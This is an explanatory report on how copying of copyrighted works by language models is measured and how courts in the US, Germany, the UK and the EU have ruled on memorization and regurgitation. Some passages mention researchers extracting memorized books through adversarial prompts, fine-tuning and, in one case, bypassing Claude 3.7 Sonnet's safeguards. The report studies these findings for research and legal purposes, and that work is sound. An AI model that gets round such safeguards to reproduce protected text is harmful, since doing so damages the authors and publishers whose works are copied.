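The last column of the table counts three events: someone hides a key, the key is under the stairs, and floodwater carries away the home.

| Sentence | ROUGE-L | Longest shared run | Events shared |
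|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copy | 0.89 | 6 words | 3 of 3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.22 | 1 word | 3 of 3 |
| Jonah | 0.61 | 4 words | 0 of 3 |
| Ellen | 0.33 | 1 word | 2 of 3 |

ROUGE-L ranks the Jonah sentence far above the paraphrase, although Jonah's story has nothing to do with Mara's. The Jonah sentence and the original share a common English pattern, which accounts for 11 of the original's 18 words. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude the Jonah sentence, but also the paraphrase. Chance overlap this large is rarer in longer passages, so overlap scores work well for lightly edited copies of a page or more, but they fail when someone rewrites the sentences.

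Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation that counts shared runs of up to four words. When they counted any continuation scoring above 0.75 as memorized, they found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did. They chose this threshold by looking at examples and warned that it could overcount or undercount.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The paraphrase would score high on this measure, but the Ellen sentence probably would too, because it is also about a hidden key and a flood.

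To decide how high a similarity score must be to indicate copying, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared 500 passages from five classics, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, with 500 passages from five others. The average similarity was about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. They set the threshold at 0.625, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, 0.1% of unrelated pairs would exceed it. They report a false-positive rate of up to 0.4% on this data, as much as four times that target.

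An output that meets the threshold resembles a book more than one classic usually resembles another. That is a low bar for an answer to a question about the book. For example, one test question asks the model to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Count Dracula. Any accurate answer will be close in meaning to that chapter, whether the model learned the story from the novel, a study guide or a film review. Alshehyari and colleagues call their threshold a screening rule and say it does not settle any legal question.

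Low similarity scores can also be misleading. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the five protected classics until it had learned them almost perfectly, then tested ways to stop it from reproducing them. With one defense, only one answer in 200 exceeded the similarity threshold. But the defense had blocked 84% of the questions before the model wrote anything, so the score is weak evidence of what the model had retained.

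### A language model as judge

A researcher can also give a language model two texts and instructions for comparing them, and the model returns a rating, usually with reasons. The disputed expert testimony in the California authors' case relied on this kind of method.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a judge designed around European copyright law. It rates writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and world-building separately. For each, it answers narrower questions on a five-level scale, and the program combines the answers. When it compares writing styles, for instance, it looks at vocabulary, word length and formality and ignores what the texts are about. Other parts of PSALM check whether the similarity could be parody or quotation, or whether it comes from a stock scene.

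A judge like this could recognize that the paraphrase tells Mara's story, and that Jonah's sentence has the same shape as the original but a different plot, which no single overlap score can show. But it finds similarity almost everywhere. When Scharrenberg and Sun tested Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature, the chatbot versions' output was already noticeably similar to the works before any fine-tuning on them. Some of these works may have been in Llama's original training data, but conventional fiction also resembles other conventional fiction. Fine-tuning raised the scores, and a later attempt to make the models forget the works lowered the scores but didn't remove every trace of the works.

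The change in a model's score is therefore more informative than the score itself. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check whether the scores correspond to infringement. They also cite an earlier tool for comparing stories, whose plot and character ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. That is good agreement about similarity, but it doesn't establish whether one story came from the other. The judge model may also have trained on the book in question, and could then fill in details that the output only hints at.

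### Counting shared events and characters

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, replaced a general impression of similarity with a checklist. Their test for non-literal copying used 118 copyrighted novels that have CliffsNotes study guides:

1. GPT-4 lists about 20 significant events from the guide's summary of a novel, and the researchers also collect the characters' names.
2. The tested model receives the beginning of a story based on one of the events, and writes an original story from there.
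3. A smaller language model checks whether each listed event occurs in the new story, and a program searches for the characters' names, ignoring any that were in the prompt.
4. The story counts as event copying if it contains more than five of the events, and as character copying if it contains more than three of the characters.

A separate test of literal copying gave each model 200 words from one of 16 books and counted cases where the ROUGE-L score for the next 50 words was above 0.8. MemFree, in the third row below, is the filter described earlier, applied to the protected books.

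| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The filter removed almost all the literal copying but had essentially no effect on the copying of events and characters. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, literal copying fell by four-fifths, while event copying more than doubled and character copying tripled. A developer who published only literal copying rates could therefore report an improvement even though the other two kinds of copying had increased. Comparing the columns does not show which kind of copying is more common, because the tests used different books, prompts and thresholds.

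When Chen and colleagues compared the event checker with human annotators, it found 87% of the events in the stories, but about a third of the events it reported were not there. The name search was more accurate, finding 95% of the characters, with only 7% of its reports wrong. Names are also better evidence that a model knows a particular book, because a model is unlikely to produce four names from the same novel by chance, whereas many stories share events such as a hero leaving home.

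Even four names do not show that the developer trained on the novel. The checklists come from study guides, so a model could have learned everything on them without training on the book itself. The checklists are also of little use outside fiction. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test another method of limiting copying, notes that shared events are usually not a problem in news articles, since facts are generally not protected by copyright. Two newspapers covering the same election will report most of the same events without either copying the other.

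Neither *CopyShield* nor PSALM shows how often today's leading models copy in this way. Both studies tested small open models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the works themselves.

### Retellings that score zero

The best glimpse of non-literal copying by larger commercial models comes from text that *Extracting books from production language models* did not count as extracted. GPT-4.1 had a near-verbatim recall of 0% for *A Game of Thrones*, but it clearly retold the book's opening. In the novel, a shadow comes out of the dark wood, tall and gaunt, with flesh as pale as milk. GPT-4.1 wrote that a shadow emerged from the trees, "tall and gaunt", with armor "pale as bone". It then used the book's own names to describe Ser Waymar fighting the Others, sword in hand, while Will looked on.

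The researchers saw repeated plot elements, themes and character names in the leftover text from all four systems and all the books they examined. Their two published examples come from randomly chosen points in GPT-4.1's output. But they did not measure how often such repetition occurred, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions.

The example is good evidence that GPT-4.1 learned what happens in the scene, but much weaker evidence that it memorized the chapter, because the television adaptation opens with the same scene and fan sites describe it in detail. The study's control novel can't separate these explanations, because the test on that novel ended at the opening snippet, before any retelling could have appeared.

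### Why it is hard to find controls for meaning

A control for exact copying only has to be comparable prose that the model was not trained on. Paraphrase is harder to control for because similar meaning arises without copying much more often than identical wording does. Two books about the same battle share facts, two detective novels share a genre, and two stories about lonely robots may share an idea that neither author took from the other. To show that an output's resemblance to a novel comes from that novel, a researcher would need a control with the same facts, genre and premise, and few such books exist.

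Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in the Hubble models by randomly choosing which sentences to plant in the training data. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, some from news stories and others made by swapping words or translating a sentence into another language and back. They planted one sentence from each pair and held back the other, then checked which one the trained model assigned a higher probability. A model trained on neither would rank the planted sentence higher half the time.

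The models preferred the planted sentence more often than chance with as few as four copies in the training data, well before exact reproduction of the Wikipedia passages became detectable. As with those passages, the effect faded once the sentences stopped appearing in the data.

This is a clean experiment because shared facts and genre cannot explain a preference between two sentences that say the same thing. But it detects retention of wording. A model that had learned only the meaning should show no preference, so the test would miss the kind of retention that leads to paraphrase.

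Another Hubble experiment comes closer to measuring retained meaning. Wei and colleagues invented biographies of fictional people, had GPT-4.1 mini reword them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the reworded versions. They removed one detail from an original biography and asked the model to pick it out of a list of at least ten candidates. It chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the test supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the model trained on exact copies, provided the biographies had appeared often enough. Some details, such as nationality, are easy to guess from others, but the birth dates and email addresses were random.

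Rewording did not always leave usable knowledge behind. Models trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions.

Invented facts work as a control because nobody can know them without having seen the training data or something derived from it. A published novel has some such facts, mainly its names and unusual plot events, but those from a famous book are all over the web, so an obscure novel is a better test case. If a model can name the minor characters of a book with few reviews, the book itself is the most likely source. When Llama continued *Sandman Slim* with the right hero but a story that isn't in the book, a checklist would have credited it with a name and probably few or none of the events.

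As with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, running the *CopyBench* procedure on novels published after a model's training cutoff would show how many matching events come from genre and hints in the prompt.

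## Which measure fits the American test of substantial similarity

When someone sues over a model's output, American courts compare it with a particular work and count only the parts of that work that copyright protects. A model may infringe an author's copyright by retelling a novel in new words, but it probably doesn't infringe any copyright by reciting a phone directory word for word. None of the measures described so far separates the protected parts of a work from the rest.

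### Copying in fact and protected expression

The plaintiff must prove substantial similarity as well as copying in fact, meaning that the output takes enough of the work's protected expression. Even then, fair use or another exception may excuse the copying.

Any resemblance can help to prove copying in fact. If a model repeats a wrong date that appears in only one history book, the error is good evidence that the date came from that book, although nobody owns a date. Substantial similarity is narrower. The court sets aside everything in the work that copyright does not protect, a step that lawyers call filtration, and compares only what remains. Haviv and colleagues list what courts remove:

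- facts, including facts that the author worked hard to discover
- ideas and styles, such as Cubism or the general shape of a detective story
- procedures and methods
- stock elements that are customary in a genre
- names, titles, slogans and other short phrases

The elements that courts filter out can change over time. A programming interface can lose protection once the whole industry relies on it, and a fictional character can gain protection as the author develops it. Fame alone does not remove protection, even from a character that everybody recognizes.

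Most of the earlier measures are relevant only to copying in fact. Membership tests and matched controls help to show that the model learned from the work, and an expert can calculate perplexity and generation probability without seeing an output. Overlap scores, near-verbatim matching and the tools for non-literal copying compare an output with the work, but they don't first filter out the elements that copyright doesn't protect, so near-verbatim matching counts fifty tokens of a phone directory the same as fifty tokens of Fitzgerald.

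### A news article and a novel

Filtration removes most of some works and very little of others. Haviv and colleagues describe the protection that is left as thin or thick.

Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence: "The council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Hale Street bridge after inspectors found cracks in two piers." A model then writes: "Two cracked piers led councilors to shut the Hale Street bridge on Tuesday, by seven votes to two." A checklist of events would count the second sentence as a complete match, since it includes the closure, the vote, the day and the cause. But all four are facts, so the model has almost certainly copied nothing that the newspaper owns. Copyright protection for a news story is thin. It covers the reporter's wording and arrangement, and in practice only verbatim or near-verbatim copying infringes it.

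Near-verbatim matching therefore suits news, provided someone checks whose words were matched. If half of a 200-word match is an official's quoted statement, the newspaper can claim only the other half.

Novels have thick protection because so much of their content is invented. The earlier paraphrase of the sentence about Mara and the brass key would not infringe by itself, since a hidden key and a flood are ideas that any writer may use. But if the model retold the whole book, keeping its characters, their relationships and the turns of the plot, the retelling could infringe without sharing any sentences with the original. Near-verbatim matching would score it at zero, as it did GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones*. A checklist of events and characters would detect it, but a reader would have to discount the stock items, because a checklist counts a hero leaving home the same as an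 original twist.

| | News article | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| What courts set aside | Facts, other people's quotations, standard phrasing | Genre conventions, stock scenes, general ideas |
| What remains | Wording and arrangement | Wording, developed characters, relationships, distinctive plot |
| What can infringe | Verbatim or near-verbatim copying | Verbatim or near-verbatim copying, and close retelling |
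| Most suitable measure | Longest near-verbatim passage | Near-verbatim passages plus a checklist of events and characters |

Many works mix thinly and more thickly protected material. A popular history has thin protection for its account of events and thicker protection for its prose, so the right measure may differ from one chapter to the next.

### Why no word count decides a case

Developers would like a safe number of words, and researchers would like a threshold to build into their software. The case law supplies neither.

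In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher copied 1,309 listings from a phone company's directory. The Supreme Court found no infringement, because names and numbers in alphabetical order contain no original expression. In *Nash v. CBS* (1990), an author complained that a television show had used his research and theories about the bank robber John Dillinger. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him because anyone may reuse any number of historical facts and theories.

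Courts have found infringement when much less text was copied. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had quoted about 300 words, or 0.15%, of Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir. The Supreme Court treated the quotations as the heart of the book and rejected the magazine's fair use defense. *Time* had canceled its deal to print an excerpt after the article appeared. The text that Grok 3 reproduced from *A Game of Thrones* was roughly twelve times as long as those quotations.

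In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit found that a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* was substantially similar to the show, although only 41 of its 643 questions included dialogue from it. The questions tested "facts" that the show's writers had made up. The court treated those facts as expression and considered the small amounts copied across all the questions together. A test that looks only for long runs of matching words would have missed most of this copying.

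The percentage of a book that a model reproduces is therefore a poor guide to infringement, whether it is high or low, and so is a minimum match length. Very short matches do have little value on their own, and most of the five-word runs counted in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are the kind of short phrase that copyright doesn't protect. An expert can help a court most by showing the matching text side by side with the original and giving the share of the book as background.

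### Regurgitation in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*

Two judges of the same California court ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025, and both had received evidence about memorization.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He had already dismissed their claim that every output of the model infringes, because, according to Knowing Machines, they had not identified any particular output that did. The remaining question was whether the training was fair use, which depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. The authors argued that Llama harmed their market because it could reproduce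 snippets of their books.

Experts for both sides tried to make Meta's Llama models repeat text from the plaintiffs' books. Judge Chhabria concluded, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that even "adversarial" prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, the 50 included punctuation marks, and Meta had trained the models further to stop them from repeating memorized text. The judge found that this was too little "to matter".

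Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B but almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so the finding may well be right for these plaintiffs but badly wrong for other authors.

The 50 words are also not a legal limit, because Judge Chhabria was weighing market harm and did not rule on whether a 50-word passage could be substantially similar to a book. He thought the authors had a much stronger argument, that Llama would flood the market with competing books, but they had offered no evidence for it. No measure of memorization could have provided it, because a model that never repeated a sentence could still write thousands of competing romance novels.

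Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*. His *Order on Fair Use* (2025), for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, assumes, as the plaintiffs contended, that each Claude model had memorized almost verbatim the books it trained on and could reproduce them on request. No experiment has found that much memorization. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ahmed and colleagues tested later that year, reproduced some books almost in full and others hardly at all.

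Judge Alsup assumed near-total memorization but still held that the training was fair use. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to filter inputs and outputs, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. A better extraction study would therefore not have helped them on this point, but an example of Claude giving a customer a chapter of one of their books might have.

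Neither ruling protects a developer whose outputs infringe. In April 2025, in the suits against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the news publishers' claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. That October he refused to dismiss the book authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their novels. He held that a reasonable jury could find an output such as ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the book. These were rulings on the pleadings, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and a jury could still disagree. But the claim over the summary, which scores zero on every verbatim measure, got further in court than the claim over snippets of up to 50 words.

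### Similarity in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Only one federal appeals court has ruled on AI training so far, in September 2026, in a case with no infringing outputs to measure. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judicial opinions. The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to train a search engine to find passages in opinions that answer a lawyer's question. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from opinions, and the drafters based thousands of the questions on headnotes.

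The dispute at trial level was about copying in fact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware said it depended on whether the drafters had taken the questions from the headnotes or from the opinions, which nobody owns. An expert for Ross stated that the questions corresponding to 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas then compared the texts himself and concluded that, for 2,243 headnotes, the question was so similar to the headnote and so different from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

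This reasoning matches that of a test with matched controls. The opinion shows how much a question would resemble the headnote if the drafter had read only the opinion, and any further resemblance needs another explanation. Judge Bibas did not use a similarity score. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that he considered himself well placed to judge substantial similarity because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

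The appeal did not test how similar two texts must be, because Ross no longer disputed that the drafters had copied the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, since it had set out to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specifically said this was not a generative AI case, although lawyers expect the parties in generative AI cases to argue over its reasoning.

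The decision does bear on filtration. Westlaw's editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters, or about 130 words, and they generally follow the court's own language. If texts this short and constrained contain protected expression, the near-verbatim recall measure, which discards every match under 100 words, is too coarse for some works. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this wrong under the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. On that view, a court should filter out most of a headnote before comparing the texts.

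### Twenty-four outputs in twenty million chats

The litigation against OpenAI, which combines suits by *The New York Times* and other news publishers with suits by book authors, has produced the first large measurement of regurgitation in real use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the US government has backed OpenAI's fair use argument. Both sides asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to rule without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 amicus briefs, arguments from people and groups outside the case (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By mid-November he had not ruled.

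PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes the brief OpenAI filed on October 23. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. The full brief is under seal.

The main difficulty with this figure is deciding what to divide by, because most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about the news. If one conversation in 10,000 touched on the content of a publisher's article, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations, and 24 reproductions would be 1.2% of them. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the conversations were a random sample, the true rate would very probably lie between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The number of reproductions also grows with use. At 1.2 per million, a service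 that handled 100 million conversations a day would reproduce text verbatim about 120 times a day, or about 44,000 times a year.

A low rate is also no defense to a claim about a particular output. Copyright protects each work separately, so a publisher that can point to one long verbatim copy of its article has some basis for a claim, even if the other 10.8 million works never appear. The rate is more relevant to fair use, where the court considers the purpose and effect of the copying as a whole. The publishers' motion covers only training, where a rate of 1.2 per million helps OpenAI argue that it copied the articles to build a tool with a different purpose.

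The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, supports the plaintiffs with an argument that does not depend on regurgitation. It contends that AI training has no transformative purpose and that unlicensed training harms an existing market for training licenses. If Judge Stein accepts this, OpenAI could lose even with a regurgitation rate of zero.

ChatGPT can also reproduce an article that it has not memorized, because its browsing feature can fetch the page and copy from it. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing this feature with training. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, argues in its own brief that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Text copied from a fetched page is a false positive in a study of memorization, like the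 Wikipedia entries that a chatbot repeats from its prompt, but it may be the clearest case of copying for a court comparing an output with an article.

### Realistic and adversarial prompts

The two sides also disagree about whose prompts should count. Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that a court should judge whether training is transformative by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. The brief formally supports neither party. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he accepts that memorization may be large in absolute terms, since even 0.001% of trillions of tokens is a lot of text. But he considers this mostly irrelevant to fair use, which he thinks depends on what models ordinarily produce, not on what determined researchers can extract.

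The best precedent for this view is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, a Second Circuit decision that binds Judge Stein. The plaintiffs' researchers searched for snippets for weeks and could assemble at most 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. In holding that Google's service was fair use, the court considered whether those fragments could replace the book and concluded that they could not. Ninety percent of a novel in the right order would be harder to dismiss, even if it took effort to get.

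Tests described as "adversarial" also take very different amounts of effort. Ahmed and colleagues had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a court could fairly treat that as abnormal use. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued the text on request, and a reader who wanted a free copy might well make the same request. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models, which ordinary chatbot users don't do but companies that build products on them routinely do. An expert who reports an extraction rate should therefore say what the tester typed, how much of the original they already had and which safeguards they bypassed.

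The line is even harder to draw for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama. A company that runs its own chatbot can filter the outputs and show a court its logs. Once Meta has released the weights, it controls neither the filter nor the prompts, and it cannot produce a sample of 20 million conversations to show how people use the model.

### Judging outputs by risk

Haviv and colleagues want to settle much of this by changing what researchers measure. They argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Tests of memorization flag generic text that copyright barely protects, and they miss characters and plots that a model reproduces in new words. In place of memorization, Haviv and colleagues would evaluate outputs by their risk of infringing, using four questions:

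1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does it persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

The first two questions follow the legal test closely, and matched controls address the fourth. The third concerns persistence, which is not part of the test for infringement. One substantially similar output can infringe even if no other prompt would produce it. Persistence shows how often a problem is likely to recur, which a developer needs to know when choosing which works to protect with a filter. Haviv and colleagues partly accept this limit, since they say benchmark results should guide mitigation and not count as findings of infringement.

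Haviv and colleagues also suggest using language models to help with filtration, on the theory that a model trained on a vast amount of text is a reasonable guide to what is common and therefore generic. This could work for boilerplate, but it is risky for famous books, because a line quoted on thousands of web pages can be as common in the training data as a stock phrase. They stress that popularity does not make expression generic, so such a tool would need some way to tell a cliché from a much-quoted sentence that one author wrote.

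The proposal is weakest on market harm. It treats market substitution as separate from infringement, a matter that may call for regulation or contracts. But its own account of infringement includes fair use as an element, and Judge Chhabria considered market effect the most important fair use factor. Once a developer pleads fair use, the court has to consider whether the model's outputs could replace the original.

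Liu and colleagues suggested that the text they extracted could stand in for the books. The argument is that if a model can recite a novel, its users have less reason to buy the novel. Courts consider potential harm as well as present harm, and in particular what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A low rate of regurgitation therefore does not fully answer the concern, since a company could later weaken its filters.

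Whether extracted text can substitute for a book depends on what the reader has to supply and pay, and on how complete the text is. A method that needs half of the book as prompts doesn't produce a substitute, and neither does one that yields scattered fragments. The version of the first Harry Potter book extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro comes much closer. It had gaps, but extracting it cost less than a paperback and required only the opening words.

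News is more exposed to substitution than novels are. A reader who hits a paywall wants one article that day, and a near-verbatim copy of 600 words replaces it entirely. Even a summary may be enough, although most news summaries support no copyright claim after filtration. Sag addresses part of this problem, writing that a developer who uses extracted information to build a direct substitute for a particular source could undermine the incentive to produce it, and that a court could weigh this under the fourth factor. To measure that harm, a publisher would need to know how many readers stop visiting its site because the chatbot's answer was good enough, which a count of matching words does not measure.

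## Which measure decides whether the model itself is a copy

A copyright owner can also claim that a model is itself an unauthorized copy of a work, even if no user ever sees any of it. According to Lemley and Cooper, if an American court agreed, the developer would have infringed by creating the model unless fair use or another defense applied, and anyone who duplicated the weights would make another infringing copy. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it could be liable for many more copies than a company that keeps its model on its own servers, even if the Llama models had memorized no more than other models.

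The remedy could also be much harsher. A developer can block an infringing output with a filter and leave the weights unchanged, but if the weights are the infringing copy, a court could order the developer to destroy them, as *The New York Times* requested in its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI. Deleting only the disputed work would be hard because developers generally can't tell which weights hold it, and Lemley and Cooper think that removing it completely may be impossible.

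The evidence therefore has to be about the weights. An output counts as evidence only if the plaintiff can rule out that the text came from the prompt or a fetched web page, or arose by chance.

American judges have rejected the claim that a model is a "derivative work", or adaptation, of every book in its training data. Judge Chhabria called it nonsensical in 2023. According to Lemley and Cooper, no American court has yet decided whether memorized text makes a model a copy, but courts in Munich and London have.

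### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, the German society that licenses composers' and lyricists' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs include Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken," according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA.

The court relied mainly on the models' output. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts, and the court took this as evidence that the models had memorized them, according to the law firm Peterka & Partners. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of tokens in memorized content were "often close to 100%". At 99% per token, a model produces a 50-token passage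 word for word about 60% of the time, so nobody needed to argue about how many attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI's models hold the lyrics only as probabilities spread across many weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court considered this irrelevant because it interpreted "reproduction" broadly under EU copyright directives. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, so the order applies to the model as well as its outputs.

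OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them, unless the owner has opted out. The court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made when it assembled its training data but not to the training of the model itself (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI announced an appeal (Härting, *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*), and Lemley and Cooper describe the case as still under appeal in 2026.

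### Melodies in Suno's music generator

On July 31, 2026, the same chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose software turns written prompts into songs. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that GEMA's claim covered the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its model in the United States on recordings it took from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction, and it stored the finished model on servers in Germany.

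GEMA gave the generator each song's lyrics, title and a style tag, but no information about the melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA submitted each prompt between 4 and 176 times, for 338 submissions in total. The outputs recognizably reproduced the melodies. The court reasoned that lyrics constrain where the stressed beats fall but can be set to entirely different tunes, so the original tune must have come from the model. Lyrics in the output would not have shown that the model contained them, because GEMA had supplied them in the prompt.

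The court did not require an exact copy. Suno's software rounds off fine detail when it converts recordings into tokens, so the finished model cannot contain the recordings themselves. The court considered which parts of a work the model had retained, rather than how much. In the OpenAI case, it had described the lyrics as taken over completely. After Suno, an exact-match extraction rate is too strict a test for music, at least in Munich, because a model can reproduce a famous tune in a new arrangement without matching any recording.

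Suno argued that its model's weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court rejected this argument because GEMA claimed only that the model had stored the six works at issue, and research shows that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B's weights may also be too small to hold 1% of its training data, yet the model memorized an entire Harry Potter book.

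The court's treatment of chance is less convincing. Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the matches, and the court answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is true of each attempt, but more attempts make a chance match more likely. If an unrelated tune had a one-in-1,000 chance of sounding like the original, 176 attempts would produce at least one match about 16% of the time. GEMA could have tested for chance matches by running the same procedure on songs released after Suno trained the model.

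The court instead compared the music note by note. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", it found that the output had taken both the melody and the song's dramatic structure, which would be hard to explain by chance. It also refused to appoint an expert because Suno had not engaged with the research in evidence or offered another explanation. A defendant who presented control results might get a different outcome.

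The number of attempts affected one of GEMA's claims, but not the finding that the model contained reproductions. Under German law, making a work available to the public requires that people can access it at a time of their choosing. The court held that users who might need 176 attempts could not do so. But it found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public by offering a model that held the songs ready for retrieval.

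The court also said that the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology. A developer could avoid that conclusion only by showing that it can prevent memorization, but no existing test can show that a model has memorized none of its training data.

The court applied American law to the training because Suno had trained in the United States, and it rejected Suno's fair use defense. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the songs had reappeared in Suno's outputs. It did not decide whether the weights are copies under American law. Suno can appeal the ruling.

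### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a stock-photo company, lost a similar claim against Stability AI in the English High Court in November 2025. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, outside Britain, so Getty argued that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The court disagreed, noting in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images, and that any single image has only a limited effect on them.

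That describes the average image well, but a model can retain almost nothing of most training images and still memorize a few. Lemley and Cooper point out that researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. Getty would have needed to show that the model could reproduce particular Getty photographs, as GEMA did with particular songs. Lemley and Cooper also caution that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what an English court would do if a model reproduced a specific photograph on request.

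Some European scholars dispute the Munich court's legal reasoning. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. That fairly describes what happens to most training data, but it does not explain how GPT-4 could recite "Männer".

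### The EU court's first generative AI case

The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such disagreements for national courts in the EU. In its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian operator of web portals alleges that Google used the company's articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. It does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating.

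Szpunar advised the court not to answer the two questions about training because they are hypothetical. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives two reasons. There is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the EU's special right for press publishers covers. A convincing membership test could have addressed only the first reason.

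Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concludes that the mining exception generally permits developers to train on protected works. He addresses "the trained model in itself" under a heading which states that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. He warns that he sometimes gives only a provisional view on hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases. This part of the opinion does not settle whether a particular model is a copy.

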